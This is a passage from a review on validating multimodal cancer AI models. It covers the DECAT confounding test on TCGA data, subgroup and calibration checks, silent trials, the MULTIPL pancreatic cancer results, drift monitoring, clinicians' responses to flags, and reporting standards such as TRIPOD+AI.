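| P_transfer | Whether classifiers trained on the reference group and on group B rank group C's patients alike | Required for every verdict except "no signal" |
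| D_quantile | How far the scores in group C differ from those in group B | Marks a signal as "spurious" |

DECAT shuffles patients or labels many times and compares each metric with its values on the shuffled data, so nobody has to choose a cut-off. It first checks whether the modalities share any structure, then whether the embedding predicts the outcome at all, then which part of the embedding holds the signal, and finally whether the signal is stable between groups. When assigning the verdict, it checks for "spurious" first, so a signal that transfers to group C but has shifting scores gets that label even if it also looks shared. This order reduces false claims of shared biology but leaves more cases indeterminate.

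The team tested DECAT on 8,979 TCGA patients with 32 kinds of cancer, using embeddings of their slides and gene expression. They trained four kinds of multimodal model on 4,938 of the patients and kept the other 4,041 for the checks. With slide embeddings from one of these models, the AUROC for mutation burden fell by 0.24 when the team compared only patients with the same cancer. It fell by 0.08 for age and 0.06 for mutations in *TP53*. Much of the apparent ability to predict mutation burden from a slide therefore came from recognising the type of cancer.

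The same thing can happen within one cancer. In breast cancer, five slide foundation models predicted mutations in the gene *CDH1* with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.89, but their AUROCs were only 0.49 to 0.54 among lobular tumours, a subtype in which this mutation is common. The models had evidently learned to recognise the subtype. DECAT's results were often inconclusive. TITAN had the largest drop, from 0.89 to 0.49, but DECAT flagged it in only 8% of 50 random splits and returned "indeterminate" in the other 92%.

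Two of the four kinds of multimodal model, CLIP and CCA, produce a single embedding per modality and don't separate shared information from the rest. With these models, DECAT falsely reported shared biology in 83–84% of the TCGA cases where there was none. That figure is somewhat unfair to DECAT, because it includes tasks confounded by cancer type that were tested on randomly divided patients. All the groups then had the same mix of cancers, so the confounding couldn't show. But DECAT also made clear errors by mislabelling signals specific to gene expression. In simulations, the false-report rate with CCA rose from near zero with 50 patients per group to 22% with 1,000. With models that separate shared from specific information, the rate on TCGA was much lower, at 12% under the strongest settings.

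DECAT could also label a real signal spurious. To test mutation burden, the team filled group C with patients whose burden was in the top quarter. If a model measured burden perfectly, its scores in group C would also lie in the top quarter, so D_quantile would be about 0.38, where zero means no difference from group B. Classifiers trained on different groups would also agree on the ranking. Under DECAT's rules, these two results together would mark the signal as spurious. The simulations can't rule this out because their groups differed only in batch effects, not in biology.

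The best evidence for DECAT is that, across 16 genes, it raised more flags for those whose AUROC fell more when measured within cancer types (correlations of 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the foundation model). But this may be because stronger predictors get more flags and also have more AUROC to lose. A flag is a good reason to break the results down by subgroup, but it doesn't prove confounding.

DECAT also misses many spurious signals. In simulations, it identified only 5–20% of those that came from a proxy, such as a staining artefact that resembles a real tissue feature. It detected about 45% of directly confounded signals when groups B and C differed in the confounder, but only 4–5% when they differed in some unrelated way. In the latter case, with CLIP and CCA, it classified 72% of the confounded signals as shared. DECAT also needs many patients. About 50 in group C were enough to detect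 the mutation burden problem when the other two groups had more than 1,400 each, but with three equal groups it took about 500 in each. Few hospitals have that many patients with both slides and gene data.

### Four checks before anyone relies on the output

A hospital can learn a great deal from simpler checks, provided it chooses the model's version and thresholds beforehand and does not change them after seeing the results.

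A hospital should first run the model on its own past patients and break down the results by site, scanner, cancer type and any subgroup that affects treatment. This check would have revealed the melanoma model's failure at once. It would also have shown that combining CT and slides in Kim and Hwang's lung cancer study worked worse at a new hospital than using either alone. Preserved-site validation by the developer is useful but can't replace this check, because the new hospital may differ from every hospital in the developer's data.

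Subgroups are often small, so each result needs a confidence interval. If a model is right for 27 of 30 patients with a rare subtype, its accuracy is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 98%. According to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), the FDA requires companies to report such intervals when they submit AI devices for approval.

The next step is to remove each modality in turn and compare the fused model with the best single-input model and with a plain model of clinical variables. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review, argues that a multimodal model should be judged by what it adds to the best simple one. One system it describes used 6,363 measurements of pancreatic tumours and blood to predict survival. A version with 589 measurements did just as well, and proteins in the blood were the most informative single source. Removing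 inputs one at a time might show that a hospital can skip an expensive test.

Removing inputs also shows how the model performs on patients who lack them. In the glioma study described earlier, this test would have shown that a slide-only model suited a hospital without gene testing better than the fused one. The model needs a separate check on past patients who actually lacked an input, because inputs are rarely missing at random.

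The third check is calibration, in which the hospital compares predicted risks with its patients' actual outcomes. This would have revealed the shift in probabilities that Thiringer and colleagues found between scanners, where AUROC barely changed. The check is worth repeating for each scanner and for patients with and without each input.

*A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new scanner model as a "major change" that requires full revalidation, while an upgrade within the same model may need only a limited comparison. In both cases, it recommends scanning a subset of slides on the old and new systems and checking whether the final outputs agree, which a laboratory can do without waiting for patient outcomes.

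The last check is a silent trial, in which the model runs on new patients and the software records its outputs but hides them from their doctors. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that this can show whether inputs arrive reliably, whether more data are missing than in past records, and whether the system is too slow or raises too many alerts.

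Timing is a particular risk for multimodal models because some inputs may arrive after the prediction is needed. Suppose 95% of a hospital's past patients have RNA results on file, but the laboratory takes three weeks to produce them and the tumour board meets after one week. A retrospective test would use RNA for nearly everyone, but most live predictions would have to be made without it, and only a live run would show this difference.

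At least two silent trials of cancer software have already taken place, though neither system was multimodal. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer* ran a slide-only biomarker model on slides created after its developers had finalised it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a similar trial in Britain's National Health Service. The team used the findings to set up the system and prepare its safety documents.

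A silent trial can't show whether the model helps. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that, because nobody sees the output, the trial can't directly show whether the model reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time. Measuring these effects requires a further stage of supervised use.

### Predicting risk is different from choosing a drug

A model can pass all four checks and still be unsuitable for the decision a doctor wants to make. The clearest example is MULTIPL, a multimodal model for advanced pancreatic cancer.

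*External validation of a multimodal machine learning system to predict outcomes* (Quan, Henault and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that combines clinical, RNA and DNA data to predict whether chemotherapy will keep a patient's cancer under control. The researchers trained it on patients from the COMPASS study and tested it on patients from another trial. Its AUROC was 0.733, compared with 0.709 for RNA alone and 0.527 for DNA alone. The quarter of patients with the best predictions lived for a median of 13.9 months, and the rest for 8.6. The researchers concluded that such models could help to guide personalised treatment.

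The second trial, *PASS-01* (2025), could test that hope because it randomly assigned patients to one of two chemotherapy regimens, modified FOLFIRINOX or gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel. The team released the results as a preprint in August 2026. According to Yesil Science's *AI fails to predict pancreatic cancer drug choice* (2026), MULTIPL had the highest C-index for overall survival of all the biomarkers compared, and patients it placed in the high-risk group died at 1.62 times the rate of the others. But no biomarker, including MULTIPL, significantly predicted which regimen would delay progression longer, which was the main question.

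Yesil Science calls MULTIPL an excellent prognostic tool. That is generous for a C-index of only 0.595.

A prognostic model predicts how a patient will do. To choose between drugs A and B, a doctor needs to know the difference that the choice makes for a patient with data x:

benefit(x) = P(survival | x, A) − P(survival | x, B)

The invented figures below show that a model can succeed at either task and fail at the other.

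| Score | Group | Alive at one year on drug A | Alive at one year on drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | High risk | 30% | 30% |
| Risk score | Low risk | 60% | 60% |
| Treatment score | Group 1 | 55% | 35% |
| Treatment score | Group 2 | 35% | 55% |

The risk score separates patients well but gives no reason to prefer either drug. The treatment score doesn't predict prognosis, since both groups average 45% survival if half of each group gets each drug, but a doctor who followed it would raise survival to 55%. The C-index is higher for the risk score and doesn't measure the benefit of following the treatment score.

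Random assignment matters because doctors tend to give harsher treatment to fitter patients. If a model uses ordinary hospital records, its estimate of a drug's effect could instead reflect the patients' fitness.

Patients for whom MULTIPL recommended gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel died at about half the rate on that regimen as on FOLFIRINOX (a hazard ratio of 0.47). Patients for whom it recommended FOLFIRINOX did equally well on both. This is only limited evidence that the model can identify the better regimen for each patient, because a regimen that works somewhat better for everyone could, by chance, show a significant difference in only one group. The right test is whether the treatment effects differ between the groups. Such a test needs about four times as many patients as a test for a single effect of the same size, and the trial had 160, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.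 These results support running a larger trial, but they don't yet justify using the model to choose drugs.

Slides may carry some information about drug benefit. The ASCO Post's *AI Biomarker May Guide Adjuvant Chemotherapy in Resected Pancreatic Cancer* reports on PANCprAId, a slide-only model built to predict the relative benefit of two regimens after surgery. In patients from a randomised trial, it identified groups that benefited differently. *Developing a Histology-Based Artificial Intelligence Biomarker to Predict Adjuvant Chemotherapy Benefit* reports 231 patients for development and 313 for validation. These patients had operable tumours, so the result doesn't support using MULTIPL, which is for advanced disease, to predict drug benefit. It does suggest that developers who want to predict drug benefit should train and test for that from the start.

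### Monitoring when outcomes take years

Once a model is in use, the hospital has to notice if its performance gets worse. A diagnosis or mutation may be confirmed within weeks, but relapse and survival take years to observe. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that methods which track accuracy or AUROC need labelled cases, so they suit periodic audits better than real-time monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate statistical tests for changes in patient data and for loss of performance. The test for data changes can run immediately, but the performance test has to wait for labels.

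The input data are the easiest thing for a hospital to monitor. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests recording the characteristics of the inputs when the hospital accepts the model and re-evaluating the model if they change. For a multimodal model, the record should include how often each modality is missing.

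Changes in a model's inputs do not reliably indicate errors. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* explains that a large shift can be harmless or harmful, depending on how it relates to the model's decision boundary. Conversely, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that performance was not a good proxy for changes in X-ray data when COVID-19 emerged. It also found that detecting these changes depended heavily on the number of images.

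*Agentic systems in computational pathology* summarises the most positive evidence, a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals. A monitor that needed no labels detected harmful changes, and updating the model when the monitor raised an alarm improved AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the original model scored at most 0.56, which is an unusually severe failure. The study was not about pathology, and a slow change in staining would be much harder to detect.

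Confidence can provide a more direct estimate of accuracy. If a model is calibrated, its average top probability equals its accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ max_c p_c(xᵢ)

where p_c(xᵢ) is the probability of class c for patient i. A fall in the average from 0.93 to 0.86 would suggest seven more errors per 100 patients. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents a tool called MOVAL that builds on this idea. Raw probabilities are usually too optimistic, especially when some classes are rare, so MOVAL corrects them separately for each class and combines several corrected scores. It estimated accuracy, F1 and AUROC better than earlier methods on ordinary and medical images with changes in how the images were taken.

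This approach still depends on the model's own confidence, so it can miss errors that don't lower that confidence. Suppose the melanoma model is used at a new clinic where only half the tumours have a high mutation burden. Its confidence is still 0.80 for every patient, so its estimated accuracy is also still 0.80, but it is now right only half the time.

The deferral rate is even simpler to track. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes control limits, a method from manufacturing that raises an alarm when a number leaves its normal range. If a model usually defers 20% of 200 weekly cases, the rate should stay between about 11.5% and 28.5% almost every week. A rise may mean a scanner has changed or more patients lack gene data. A fall should also raise an alarm, because it can mean the model has become overconfident. In Lee's supply-chain experiments, for example,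 answer sets shrank just as they stopped containing the correct answer. No published cancer study appears to have measured how closely the deferral rate follows actual errors.

A hospital can measure errors directly with an audit, in which a specialist rereads a random sample of the cases the model answered confidently, without seeing its output. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests such audits for X-rays that software has cleared as normal, and warns that adverse event reports are too rare to rely on. The sample has to be fairly large. If 2% of confident answers are wrong, an audit of 50 cases has a 36% chance of finding no errors, while an audit of 150 has a 5% chance.

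The radiology societies suggest comparing the software's output with the radiologist's final report as a cheaper substitute. This works well during a silent trial, when radiologists don't see the output. Once they can see it, they may follow it, in which case the two will agree even when both are wrong.

Rereading doesn't work for survival predictions, but the hospital can at least check early outcomes. If 400 patients have an average predicted risk of 10% for relapse within a year, about 40 should relapse, give or take about 6. If 60 do, the hospital should investigate without waiting for the five-year results. This check also catches a change that the other monitors miss. If a new drug halves the relapse rate, the slides, the gene data and the model's confidence all stay the same, but every predicted risk is twice as high as it should be.

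Few hospitals seem to do all this. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* finds only a few recent reports of monitoring systems in live use. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* says that many institutions deploy AI without a sustainable way to monitor it, and recommends making someone responsible for monitoring and agreeing on "stop rules" in advance. According to Yost and colleagues, nobody has clearly defined when a cancer model needs recalibration or full revalidation after it moves to a new site or treatments change.

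### What clinicians do with a flag

A flag prevents harm only if the person who sees it responds well. Clinicians can start to ignore warnings that appear too often, and they can trust a wrong answer because no warning came with it.

Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 slides wrong. A monitor with the same detection rates as in the earlier deferral example flags 12 of the errors and 157 correct predictions. Only 7% of the flags mark an error, a smaller share than in that example because errors are rarer here. A pathologist who rereads a dozen flagged slides and finds nothing wrong may start to skim the rest.

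The unflagged slides may be a bigger problem, because pathologists may read them less carefully. Suppose pathologists catch 14 of a model's 20 errors when they read every slide carefully without flags. A monitor then flags 12 of the errors. The pathologists catch 11 of those, but only 2 of the 8 it missed, because they trust the unflagged slides more. They now catch 13 errors in total, so the monitor has made care slightly worse even though it detects most errors.

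Measurements of this effect in cancer pathology are hard to find. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* names automation bias (accepting a computer's answer too readily), over-reliance, alert fatigue and loss of skill as risks, but offers no data on how often they occur. It recommends periodically testing how well pathologists do without the software. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, on brain scans, argues that having no flags is also a problem, because doctors who can't tell which outputs to trust have to verify every one, and the software adds to their work.

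In *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, Pan (2026) says a surgeon or pathologist should override a model when the input is of poor quality, a key modality is missing, confidence is below a validated threshold, or the output conflicts with anatomy, guidelines or the patient's goals. The hospital should log each override and what happened to the patient, and return to standard care if the system fails. The log could answer some of the open questions, such as whether clinicians who ignored a flag or overrode a confident answer were usually right.

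Pan also cites a study in which an AI classifier raised pathologists' accuracy from 75% to 92% when they assessed how colorectal cancer grows in the liver. The study measured the benefit of the classifier's answers, not of warnings that those answers might be wrong. To find out whether its flags help, a hospital would have to compare how pathologists perform with and without them, including on cases where the model is confident but wrong.

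A flag is probably also more useful to a pathologist if it gives a specific reason instead of just "low confidence". "No RNA data", "unfamiliar scanner" and "adenocarcinoma and squamous carcinoma about equally likely" each suggest a different next step.

### What regulators and reporting standards require

Yost and colleagues describe the two documents that dominate the assessment of medical prediction models. TRIPOD+AI is a standard for reporting a model's predictors, outcomes, sample size, missing data and performance, but it doesn't cover whether the study was sound or the model is ready for patients. PROBAST+AI helps a reviewer judge whether the choice of participants, predictors, outcomes or analysis could have biased the results, and whether the results apply to the intended setting, but it sets no threshold for clinical use. Neither specifies how to check a survival model's calibration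 at the time points that matter in cancer.

A paper can satisfy every item of the TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist and still rely on poor outcome labels or on test data that leaked into training. Journals have mostly recommended reporting standards without enforcing them, and Yost and colleagues want editors to reject papers submitted without the completed checklist.

They also find that the FDA's guidance on decision support and its principles for good machine learning practice do not require developers to follow any of these frameworks. They propose matching the evidence required to the claim being made, as the European Society for Medical Oncology's framework does for AI biomarkers. That framework sets different requirements for software that measures a known biomarker, screens for one indirectly, or proposes a new one. Under such a rule, MULTIPL's survival results would not support a claim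 about drug choice. They would also make follow-up studies a condition of clearance, especially for models that can change after release.

For multimodal models, the largest gap is the lack of guidance on missing inputs. The extension that Yost and colleagues propose would also cover validation across scanners, stains and sequencing platforms, documentation of batch corrections, and proof of what each modality contributes. They point out that reviewers can ask for most of this now. Until reviewers do, researchers can meet the reporting standard on missing data by stating that they excluded everyone without RNA results. A hospital that reads the paper will then know how they handled missing data, but not how the model performs for its own patients who never had the test.
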